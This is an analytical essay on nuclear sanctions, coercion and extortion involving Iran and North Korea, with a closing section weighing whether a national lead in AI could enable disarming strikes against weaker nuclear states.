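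Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was publicly threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that anyone who blamed Iran for the loss of monitoring was confusing cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that nothing technical prevented inspectors from going in.

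Iran has an obvious interest in keeping others uncertain about its uranium. It also has the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe in Iraq, because inspectors who found the uranium would show Iran's enemies where to strike. Iran complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. Even a fully cooperative Iran might now struggle to account for every kilogram if some of it lies under collapsed tunnels. Saddam could never prove that he had destroyed his weapons because he did it without witnesses, and Iran could likewise be unable to prove what happened to its uranium, though not by choice.

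Bombing put Iran's main enrichment plants out of action, which the 2015 agreement did not attempt. But the agreement left Iran with almost no enriched uranium, and inspectors knew where it was. After the strikes, an unknown share of 440 kilograms of enriched uranium remained in unknown places. The agreement therefore left much less risk that Iran would make a few bombs in secret, though someone who mainly feared a large Iranian enrichment industry in the 2030s might still prefer the result of the strikes.

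### The programmes that never began

Iran's defiance is a poor guide to how well sanctions work. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that they mostly fail against nuclear weapons programmes that are already running but deter other states from starting one. The threat became believable in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring the United States to cut off aid to countries seeking the bomb. Governments that depended on American trade or protection then had good reason not to begin. The governments that went ahead anyway had little to lose or badly wanted a weapon, so they were also the least likely to give in when the sanctions came.

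Suppose twenty governments consider starting a nuclear programme and the threat of sanctions deters fifteen. The other five start one and continue despite sanctions. Someone who counted only imposed sanctions would conclude that the policy failed every time, even though the threat had deterred three-quarters of the governments.

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. Miller also found that after the US sanctions policy began, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to seek a bomb. His thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014), adds that a threat of sanctions can stop an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had not expected to be punished. Of his case studies, Taiwan and Pakistan,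 only Taiwan stopped its programme.

Julia MacDonald, another reviewer in the ISSF roundtable, called Miller's account of American sanctions convincing and well supported. But countries that depended on the United States often had its military protection too, and so had less need of a bomb. Either protection or the fear of sanctions would produce the pattern Miller found, so their effects are hard to separate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also gaining members in the same decades.

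Iran fits his theory well. It began its weapons work after breaking with the United States, when it had little American trade or aid left to lose. Washington then needed help from Europe and Asia to put serious economic pressure on Iran, and arranging that took until 2012. The sanctions could still have been worth imposing if they warned other governments that a nuclear programme would bring similar penalties.

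For sanctions to end a programme, the target must also believe they will stop. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief, and suggests that governments guarantee exports to a country that has made a deal so that nervous companies will trade with it. He also advises lifting some sanctions imposed for other reasons. In 2016 Iran received neither export guarantees nor relief from those other sanctions.

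### What other governments took from the attacks

In June 2026, days after the memorandum, Kim Jong Un told his party's central committee that North Korea would keep expanding its nuclear forces. He called this the only way to cope with an unpredictable world, according to The News International's *Kim Jong Un defends North Korea’s nuclear status* (2026). AsiaOne's *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026) reports that he attributed "astonishing incidents and events" to the "gangster-like" greed of hegemonic powers. Kim also blamed American policy for worsening the bloodshed in the Middle East.

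He would have said much the same without the war, since North Korea had drawn this conclusion years earlier. North Korea also had an immediate use for the argument. *North Korea plays US-China rivalry card to justify 'irreversible' nuclear status* (Park, 2026) reports analysts' view that Pyongyang was seeking Russian and Chinese support before the fighting in Iran ended and Washington was free to press the North to disarm. The speech is good evidence that the attacks on Iran made North Korea's position easier to defend, but it does little to show that they changed it.

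The attacks could matter more to a government that has not yet decided whether to seek a bomb. It might conclude that Iran's mistake was to stop short of one, since the United States has never attacked North Korea in this way. It could equally conclude that Iran should not have come so close, because the programme brought two decades of pressure and never protected the country. Its conclusion would depend on whether it thought it could finish a weapon before anyone noticed, and few governments could be sure of that.

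Iranian officials draw their lesson from the fact that both attacks came during negotiations and that the United States left an agreement Iran had kept. According to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), Araghchi said on 6 December that the Americans had betrayed every negotiation partway through, and that Iran was still willing to talk but "there is no trust". He did not mention Iran's own record of concealment or its attacks on shipping after the June memorandum.

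## Did the weapons let weak states extort concessions, or only deter attack?

North Korea says that its nuclear weapons protect it from attack, whereas William Perry accused the rogue states of wanting to "blackmail world powers". A deterrent threat, such as "Attack me and I will retaliate", requires the stronger side only to hold back. A compellent threat, such as "Pay me or I will do harm", requires it to give something up. According to Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, the political scientist Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat, unlike a deterrent one, invites more such threats.

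### Why extortion is harder to believe

Suppose a weak government would lose 1,000 if the United States destroyed it. If American troops are already advancing on its capital, it expects to lose most of that anyway. Firing a nuclear weapon would add little to its losses and might stop the advance, so an attacker has to take the possibility seriously. But if Washington has merely refused to send food worth 10, firing would turn a loss of 10 into a loss of 1,000. Both sides know this, so a threat to fire unless the food arrives sounds like a bluff.

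In 1960 Schelling described a partial way to make a suicidal threat believable, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. He later compared it to two climbers roped together on a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one of them can start dancing near the edge. Governments do much the same when they put missiles on alert or shell a disputed island, because they accept some risk of their own destruction without having to choose it.

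Threatening to risk war gives a weak government only limited leverage, because it shares the risk. If its destruction would be a loss of 1,000, a 2 per cent chance of destruction is an expected loss of 20. The government might take that chance for something worth 50, but not for a shipment worth 10. The threat works best in self-defence, when a government usually has the most at stake.

Desperate governments are an exception. If a government already has an even chance of falling to famine or a coup, it has on average only 500 left to lose, and the same 2 per cent risk means an expected loss of only 10. Pressure that weakens a government can therefore make its threats more believable.

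### Do nuclear states get their way more often?

A dataset by the political scientist Sechser covers 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. States with nuclear weapons got full compliance from states without them in 6 of 33 cases (18 per cent), compared with 46 per cent in all the other cases. Sechser thinks a nuclear threat was plausibly involved in only one of the six successes, the Soviet demand in 1956 that France withdraw from the Suez Canal.

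Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, concluded that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". Their book based on this work, reviewed by Perkovich (2017) in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, counts a threat as successful only if the target gave way before the challenger used force. By that measure, nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent. The nuclear states had only ten successes, and three of those were a single event, the withdrawal of Serb heavy guns from around Sarajevo, which the dataset counts once each for the United States, Britain and France.

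Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear threats failed to win concessions. A nuclear strike is a poor way to take territory or free hostages, and a strong state usually has conventional forces that would work better. Other countries would punish a government that used nuclear weapons for gain. The state making the threat also tends to care less about winning something new than its target cares about keeping what it has.

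Other scholars reached the opposite result with a different dataset, International Crisis Behavior. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, found that between 1945 and 2000 nuclear states were more likely to win crises against states without nuclear weapons, and that these crises were shorter. Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) found that when both sides in a crisis had nuclear weapons, the side with more of them won more often.

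Kroenig reasons that a crisis between nuclear states is a contest over who will accept the greater risk of war, and that the side that would suffer less from a war can accept more risk. If both sides value the prize at 50, and war would do 500 units of harm to one and 1,000 to the other, the first can accept a 10 per cent chance of war and the second only 5 per cent, so the side that would suffer more should back down first.

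Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted.

| Study | Cases with a nuclear state | What counts as winning | Share with an actual nuclear threat to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 50 pairings of challenger and target | The target complies before any use of force | 12% |
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairings in 36 crises | Gaining concessions, or making the opponent drop its demands | 6% |
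| Kroenig | 52 pairings in 20 crises | Achieving one's basic aims in the crisis | 17% |

A state that fends off a demand can count as a winner in the second and third rows. That is deterrence, which nearly everyone agrees nuclear weapons are useful for. The studies can therefore all be correct about their own data.

The statistical results can also all be misleading. In an online debate, Kroenig (2013) called the results from Sechser's dataset "nothing short of bizarre" because they suggest that militarily weak states are better at coercion than strong ones, which he took as a sign of faulty coding. But Sechser's bargaining model allows for this, because strong states tend to demand more. Beardsley made a better objection in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, arguing that ambitious states and states in dangerous places are the most likely to build nuclear weapons, so their record may reflect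 their disputes rather than the weapons. He also questioned which side the dataset should call the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis.

The last column of the table comes from *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024), a draft of an article that Security Studies published in June 2026. Downes and Glaser found that hardly any of the cases involved a nuclear threat to compel. By their count there have been ten such threats since 1945, and three worked: the American warning to Japan after Hiroshima, the American alert over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. They think the balance of weapons is a poor guide to the rest because states that expect to lose a confrontation usually stay out of it, so those that stay in are evenly matched in strength and determination. Surprise is an exception, because Japan could not have allowed for a bomb that it did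 not know existed.

None of this supports the idea that a small arsenal can extort concessions from a superpower. None of the ten threats came from a small state against a far stronger one, and Sechser's data end in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Kroenig's theory, the most favorable to nuclear coercion, would normally predict that North Korea backs down, because it would suffer far more than the United States in a nuclear war. North Korea could prevail only if it cared much more about what was at stake.

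North Korea's most explicit attempt to extort concessions shows how hard such threats are to classify. In 2013 Kim Jong Un threatened a pre-emptive nuclear attack unless the Security Council lifted sanctions and the United States and South Korea curtailed their military exercises. The sanctions stayed in place and the exercises continued. Perkovich reports that Sechser and Fuhrmann list the threat as a failed attempt at coercion. Downes and Glaser class it as deterrence and leave it out.

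### What North Korea sold

North Korea had more success with threats to build weapons than with threats to use them. In 1994, its threat to extract plutonium from its used reactor fuel was credible even if its government was rational. Doing so would have risked an American attack but would not have been suicidal, and it would have given North Korea something it may well have wanted anyway.

The fuel oil and reactors of the Agreed Framework were extorted if North Korea had built its nuclear plants in order to be compensated for closing them. If it would have built bombs without a deal, the United States was giving aid in exchange for real restraint. The second explanation fits the dates better, because North Korea was already running or building its three reactors before Washington offered anything. But North Korea had promised in 1985 not to make nuclear weapons, so critics who called the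 deal blackmail were right that the United States was rewarding it for conduct it had already promised.

A tunnel at Kumchang-ri is the harder case. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that North Korea was digging a huge underground complex there, near Yongbyon, and that intelligence officials suspected it was a secret reactor or reprocessing plant. The Agreed Framework did not yet give anyone the right to inspect it. North Korea offered to allow an inspection for $300 million, and Washington said it would not pay for access.

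In March 1999 the two governments agreed on visits anyway, and Washington soon announced about 600,000 tonnes of food aid, part of it tied to a potato-growing project. The American team that visited in May found a large, unfinished and nearly empty set of tunnels, with no reactor or reprocessing plant.

The Clinton administration described its food aid to North Korea as humanitarian. North Koreans were hungry, but hunger alone does not easily explain the timing of the aid, which peaked after the worst of the famine. According to the Congressional Research Service, American food aid rose from 200,000 tonnes in 1998 to almost 700,000 in 1999, then fell to 265,000 in 2000.

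So the United States supplied the oil mostly in exchange for limits on North Korea's nuclear program, and much of the food was relief that officials timed to suit their diplomacy. The food tied to the Kumchang-ri visit came closest to extortion, because North Korea only had to let Americans see a secret site, which turned out to be empty tunnels. But Congress was threatening to stop funding the Agreed Framework, and the visit removed the best argument for doing so. At least some of the food also went to people who needed it.

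### Blackmail or tit for tat?

Leon Sigal thinks North Korea was playing tit for tat rather than blackmailing the United States, cooperating when the United States cooperated and retaliating with provocations when it broke its promises. On this view, the United States could have stopped the provocations by keeping its promises.

The opposing view is that North Korea created crises, won concessions for ending them, and then created new ones. Robert Gates, Obama's first Defense Secretary, said in 2009 that he was tired of "buying the same horse twice".

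The two readings differ on when North Korea should have caused trouble. If Sigal is right, it should have done so after the United States broke its commitments. If North Korea was practising extortion, it should also have done so after winning concessions, because these would have shown that threats work.

Until 2007 the timing of events mostly fits Sigal's argument. In September 1999, four months after the visit to Kumchang-ri, North Korea paused its long-range missile tests and Clinton announced that he would ease sanctions. North Korea restarted Yongbyon after the oil stopped, tested a bomb after the Treasury's action against its bank in Macau, and shut Yongbyon down again once it got the money back. The later record fits Gates's argument better, since the rocket launches of 2009 and 2012 did not follow any comparable American breach.

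However, timing can't fully distinguish extortion from tit for tat. An extortionist that wants more concessions later also has reason to keep its bargains, and a government playing tit for tat may punish slights that its opponent doesn't know it has committed.

The size of the payments is better evidence. American aid to North Korea shrank as its arsenal grew, the opposite of what we would expect if nuclear weapons were good for extorting money. Most of the aid arrived before the first nuclear test, when North Korea had at most a handful of bombs. Almost none has arrived since the second test, and North Korea now receives none, though it has about 60 warheads. It also asked for large sums that it never got, including, in 2000, $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles.

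The American offers reported in November 2026 are a partial exception, since a formal end to the Korean War would be a substantial gain for Kim. But Washington would be granting it in exchange for limits on testing, and Kim turned the offer down.

The evidence for extortion is even weaker for the other three states. Saddam denied having weapons, so he could hardly threaten anyone with them. Libya got sanctions lifted, but it agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the Lockerbie families. Iran's nuclear programme won it relief from sanctions, but most of those sanctions had been imposed because of the programme. Iran came closer to extortion when it blockaded the Strait of Hormuz and got permission to sell oil within four months, but it had been attacked first and did this without a nuclear weapon.

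### Theft behind a shield

North Korea also raises money by theft, which doesn't depend on anyone believing its threats. On 29 October 2026 hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, mostly within about twenty minutes. *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they got in through a compromised laptop. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea and linked the theft to a long-running campaign it calls TraderTraitor (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, 2026). American agencies have repeatedly warned that such thefts help pay for North Korea's weapons.

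North Korea may not keep all of it. Binance said it had located about $3 billion with its partners' help, and two companies that issue digital dollars, Tether and Circle, froze almost $2.4 billion between them. Meanwhile, the hackers were converting what they could into another currency, Ethereum.

North Korea's cryptocurrency theft is not extortion, because the thieves make no demand. But the country's weapons could still be protecting them. The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026) reports that the United States asked exchanges and other firms to block transactions with the hackers' addresses. That is a mild response to the theft of more money than many countries spend on defence.

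The US response to the hacking would probably have been mild even if North Korea had had no nuclear weapons. Governments seldom use force over theft from a private company, and Washington has usually answered foreign hackers with indictments and sanctions. The United States also did not strike back for more serious acts long before North Korea had a bomb. North Korea seized the American spy ship Pueblo in 1968 and held the crew for eleven months, and in 1969 it shot down a US Navy aircraft, killing 31 people. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested the broader belief that nuclear weapons let a state use low-level violence with impunity. Perkovich says they found little evidence for it, though they allowed that Russia's actions in Ukraine might be an exception.

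The weapons do limit how far any retaliation could go. Washington can't answer theft by threatening to overthrow Kim's government, because that is the threat his warheads are best at deterring. If North Korean hackers did something much worse, such as shutting down hospitals across a country, this limit would matter more than it did in October.

### When paying looks cheap

An official facing a real extortion threat might still want to concede. If the threat is to do 1,000 units of harm, and the official thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of being carried out, the expected harm from refusing is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. Making a concession worth 10 units to remove the threat looks better than refusing.

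If the payment leads to one more demand for 10, which refusing would have prevented, the total rises to 20 and paying is no better than refusing. A third demand makes paying worse. More generally, if every payment has a chance *q* of leading to another demand of the same size, the expected total is 10 / (1 − *q*). This exceeds 20 when *q* is above one half, so an official who thinks each payment is more likely than not to bring another demand should refuse the first one.

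Payment can also change the threat. If the threatener spends the 10 on a better missile and the chance of harm rises to 4 per cent, the expected cost of refusing the next demand rises from 20 to 40, and the threatener can ask for nearly that much. If the payment instead buys a real limit that halves the harm the threatener could do, the expected cost of refusing falls from 20 to 10, and later demands should shrink too. This is why paying North Korea to leave its reactor idle was a better idea than paying it to behave.

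The 2 per cent is the weak point in the calculation, because nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The answer depends heavily on that figure. At 0.5 per cent the official should refuse to pay 10, and at 5 per cent paying 40 looks sensible. A state making threats therefore gains from seeming a little unpredictable.

### One payer and many challengers

So far the official has faced only one threatener, but the United States faced several, and others might have been watching. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a similar problem faced by a chain store.

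The chain has shops in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 there. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market and earn 2, or start a price war in which both earn nothing. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. The rival in the nineteenth town knows that a price war there would therefore achieve nothing, so it opens and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain earns 2 × 20 = 40.

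Yet if the chain fought in the first town and this scared off the other nineteen rivals, it would earn 19 × 5 = 95. Selten accepted the logic but said that in the chain's place he would fight the early rivals anyway. In 1982 other economists showed why this could be rational. If the rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain will always fight, an ordinary chain has good reason to fight early so that they stay unsure.

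A rule of refusing all concessions works like the price war, in that the strong state accepts some risk now to discourage later challengers. If carrying out a threat would hurt the state making it, and everyone knows the target never concedes, making the threat is pointless. Sechser makes a similar argument with the roles reversed, about weak states that resist in order to look tough.

A state that refuses every threat may be harmed before its refusals start to deter others. In the example, a state that gives in to fifty such threats loses 500. If it refuses all fifty, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being carried out, it loses 1,000 on average, and there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is carried out. Refusing breaks even only if it prevents half the threats from being made. The losses may also be harder to survive than a shop chain's losses in a few price wars, because a country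 may not recover from losing a city. Its voters are unlikely to accept such a loss on the grounds that it deters later extortion.

A policy of refusing concessions also has to be believable. An American president can promise never to make them, but a successor can break that promise, and after one exception every challenger learns to hold out for another. A strict ban on concessions would also have ruled out the 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium program.

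There is little sign that paying North Korea encouraged imitators, the risk raised by the chain-store argument. Hardly any government started a nuclear weapons programme after 1994. Syria probably did, with North Korean help, but it kept its reactor secret and sought no concessions. Other governments could also see that North Korea's programme had brought it isolation and sanctions, and few would have accepted those in exchange for some fuel oil.

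A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. The dominant power would pay for limits that inspectors can check, in instalments that stop if the limits fail, and would never pay anyone merely for not attacking. Under this rule, the United States could have supplied the oil and would have refused Kim's demands of 2013. But anyone could still exploit the rule by building something, or appearing to, in order to be paid to give it up. North Korea demanded $300 million for access to tunnels that turned out to be empty, and the United States refused to pay but sent food.

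## Would a lead in AI remove the leverage that military superiority did not?

A weak state's threats, whether they deter or extort, depend on its ability to do harm. American superiority never took that ability away from North Korea, because no attack could destroy its artillery quickly enough to protect Seoul. A large enough lead in AI might take away weaker states' ability to do harm. They would then have little to bargain with, and the years 1991–2015 would be a poor guide to their behavior.

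Most of the argument is about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy attacks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to remove it. The attacker could destroy every weapon at once, cut the communications leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles that survived.

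### How AI could disarm a weaker state

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming attack has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. At those prices, nobody can win an arms race by building interceptors. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, a missile shield would become cheaper than the missiles it stops.

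Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, because desk work makes up so much of the price of a rocket or satellite. At two American launch companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration, legal work and sales account for another 21 or 22 per cent. A star tracker, the camera that tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

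These figures don't quite support the forecast. If AI did all of that desk work for nothing, the companies' costs would fall by between half and about two-thirds, so a tenfold fall would also need much cheaper parts and manufacturing. The interceptor in the example also becomes a hundred times cheaper, not ten times, and a tenfold fall would only bring its cost down to that of the missile. Against an opponent as poor as North Korea, though, that would be enough, because the United States could afford many interceptors for every missile.

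With lower costs, the leading country could launch hundreds of radar satellites to look for missile trucks and the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface. Satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds a shield of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. It also suggests striking without warning in peacetime, when most launchers sit in known garrisons. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a reply, and cyber attacks could confuse them for longer.

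Faster science might matter as much as cheaper production. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made progress that would otherwise have taken a century. The last of the twelve planned US missile submarines would then enter service facing detectors fifty years ahead of anything expected in its lifetime.

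*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* reaches the bleakest conclusion for weaker states. It predicts that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead will grow until it can overpower everyone. A smaller country might side with the likely winner and hope for protection, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", but it would have "absolutely no recourse" if its protector turned on it. The conclusion follows if access to AI outweighs everything else in a conflict, but the paper assumes this without showing it.

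### Why a first strike would still be a gamble

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think submarines will stay easier to hide than to find. An attacker must search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar and distorts the sounds that carry far enough to be useful. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. The defender can also make the search harder, for example by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

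On land, a country can protect its mobile missile launchers by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. None of this requires good AI. During the war over Kuwait, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile launchers for weeks, and a US Air Force survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed a single one. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be almost 7 kilometres away when a missile arrives ten minutes later, anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. The attacker has to keep watching every truck at once and redirect each missile in flight.

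Missile defence needs to improve more than tracking does. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each incoming warhead would stop about 96 per cent of them, but the interceptors would run out after eleven warheads. Winter-Levy says Washington is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and could perhaps block North Korea's long-range missiles, though not Russia's.

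Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, too deep for a nuclear bomb to destroy. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead. An attacker who wrote software to disable such systems could test it only on a model of them, because a test on the real network might look like the start of a war.

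James Fearon makes the broadest case against a disarming strike in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, without a rehearsal, and he doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs past determined governments, and a small nuclear device might get in the same way. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is worried about American missile defences.

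AI could also help the defender hide. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may prove better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

All these objections assume that people can roughly foresee an AI's limits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that once we allow AI any power consistent with physics, we can say nothing sensible about policy. That is a good reason to set the possibility of such an AI aside when planning, but it doesn't make that possibility less likely.

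The debate is also mostly about Russia and China, but North Korea would be an easier target because it is small and has perhaps 60 warheads. A missile shield that Russia could overwhelm might stop everything North Korea fired at America. North Korea would probably be able to threaten Seoul for longer, because interceptors designed to protect American cities would not stop artillery shells.

### Fifty warheads

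Suppose a weak state has 50 warheads and the attacker has the same chance of eliminating each one, whether on the ground or in flight. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of eliminating all 50 is the chance of eliminating one, raised to the 50th power.

| Chance of eliminating each warhead | Chance that none survives | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
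| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

A first strike with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each warhead nearly always leaves at least one intact. A missile shield that stops 80 per cent of the survivors helps a great deal, because it cuts each warhead's chance of getting through to 1 per cent, which moves the attacker to the second row. The defender can undo such gains by building more warheads. Against 500 warheads instead of 50, even a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one gives only a 61 per cent chance that none survives.

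Real failures are rarely independent. If the 50 warheads were on five submarines, ten on each, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, the chance that no warhead survived would rise from 61 to 95 per cent. But any failure would leave at least ten warheads, instead of usually just one. If the whole attack relied on a single computer system with a 99 per cent chance of working, it would destroy all 50 warheads 99 times in 100 and leave all 50 the other time. On average, half a warhead survives in all three cases.

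When an attacker's failures to destroy individual targets are linked, a perfect strike is more likely, but a failed one is far worse. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be enough to ruin the attacker.

An attacker also knows least about these failures. It can fire at practice targets to learn how often its missiles miss, but that won't reveal whether the enemy has an undetected submarine or has fed the attacker's software false data for years. If its weapons work 99.9 per cent of the time in trials, but there is a 10 per cent chance of some shared fault that would leave survivors, the chance of complete success is about 86 per cent. Better weapons could never raise it above 90 per cent. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president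 who remembered the intelligence on Iraq might well doubt the report.

Whether an attacker needs complete success is a political question. Most academic specialists think that if even a tenth of a large arsenal got through, the result would be so terrible that destroying the rest would bring no useful advantage. The US government has long held a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

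Both positions make sense, but in different circumstances. In peacetime, a handful of surviving warheads should still deter an attack, since in 1994 an estimate of 52,000 American casualties in a non-nuclear war helped to discourage one. But a president convinced that a nuclear attack was coming anyway would have good reason to strike first if that meant losing two cities instead of twenty. An AI that could find most of an enemy's weapons would therefore weaken deterrence most during a crisis.

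A country might also decline to use such an advantage. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to moral and political restraint. That is somewhat reassuring, but one case is weak evidence that every future government with the same opportunity would hold back.

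### What a surviving deterrent protects

If weaker states keep some nuclear weapons, a lead in AI will still change what they can resist. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk. A weak state can win such an auction when its survival is at stake, but seldom when the stakes are lower.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a country with a large lead in AI could win wars fought through allies or over distant territory, because nobody would believe a rival's threat to use nuclear weapons over them. It would still have to stay out of its rivals' home territory. The United States was in a similar position from 1991, when it could drive Iraq out of Kuwait but could not safely attack North Korea.

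### Cheap weapons for the weaker side

AI may give weaker states new ways to do harm while threatening the ones they already have. Fearon expects this "democratization" of weapons of mass destruction to be a bigger danger than a disarming strike, mainly because it would also help non-state groups.

The effect of AI would vary between weapons. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, and Iran and Libya spent years and a great deal of money on plants to make it. AI can give advice on centrifuges but can't replace them. Biological weapons depend much more on expertise, which AI can supply most easily. A government that could never afford North Korea's nuclear programme might be able to afford a biological one.

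An engineered disease would be an awkward weapon to bargain with. An epidemic could spread back to the country that started it, and Fearon thinks human genetic variation would make it hard to design a disease that spared one population. The weaker state would also have to prove that it had the weapon, which Libya never did with its hidden chemical munitions, and do so without revealing enough for its opponent to prepare a vaccine.

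Cheap conventional weapons avoid some of these problems. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields, which shows that distance does little to protect a large country. But Iran's ability to close the Strait of Hormuz did not prevent the war of 2026. Cheap weapons may let many more states punish a dominant AI power without deterring it from attacking.

A weaker state also doesn't need the best AI for this. The stronger side has to guard against every way through its defenses, so a weaker state can succeed by finding one that was missed, possibly with methods that are years old.

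### How large is the lead in late 2026?

The United States has an enormous lead over China in computing power, largely because Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces far fewer than its American rival Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and will reach about 141,000 early in 2028.

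AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which suggests that it produces roughly 200 times as much computing power. In 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much memory but to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would still give it about 100 times Huawei's computing power.

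These are two companies, however, and Nvidia sells to much of the world. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Part of the American lead therefore depends on what Washington allows Nvidia to sell.

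The lead in AI models is far smaller. Pimpale puts it at about seven months. *The Great AI Game*, from the Vienna research institute oiip, notes that models anyone can download have consistently caught up with the best ones within months. The American lead may be larger than public models suggest, because companies have not released some of their strongest ones.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to turn it into the ability to disarm its rivals. If China stayed seven months behind, it would have the same AI before the United States had finished a third of that work. A disarming strike would still be possible, because China would also need time to build its defences, and the lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. But no public evidence as of late 2026 shows a lead large enough to make China's nuclear weapons useless. North Korea and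 Iran are much further behind and have no comparable AI industry, though they can download the same models as everyone else.

A narrow breakthrough could matter sooner than a general lead in AI. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to break into an enemy's missile-warning systems outright, but could help to confuse or delay them because it is good at finding software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model demonstrated.

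Pruet and colleagues also list codebreaking among the advances that could upset deterrence. A country that could read or forge an enemy's messages might delay a launch order, or cause a panic by accident. If a company's AI found a weakness in widely used codes and the company told only its own government, that government would suddenly gain this ability, and its rivals might not know.

Even so, breaking ordinary codes would probably not be enough to disable a nuclear arsenal. Governments protect launch orders more carefully than internet traffic, and Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If those codes are truly random and never reused, no mathematical discovery can break them. The advantage might also not last long, because another company's AI, perhaps in another country, might find the same weakness in ordinary codes.

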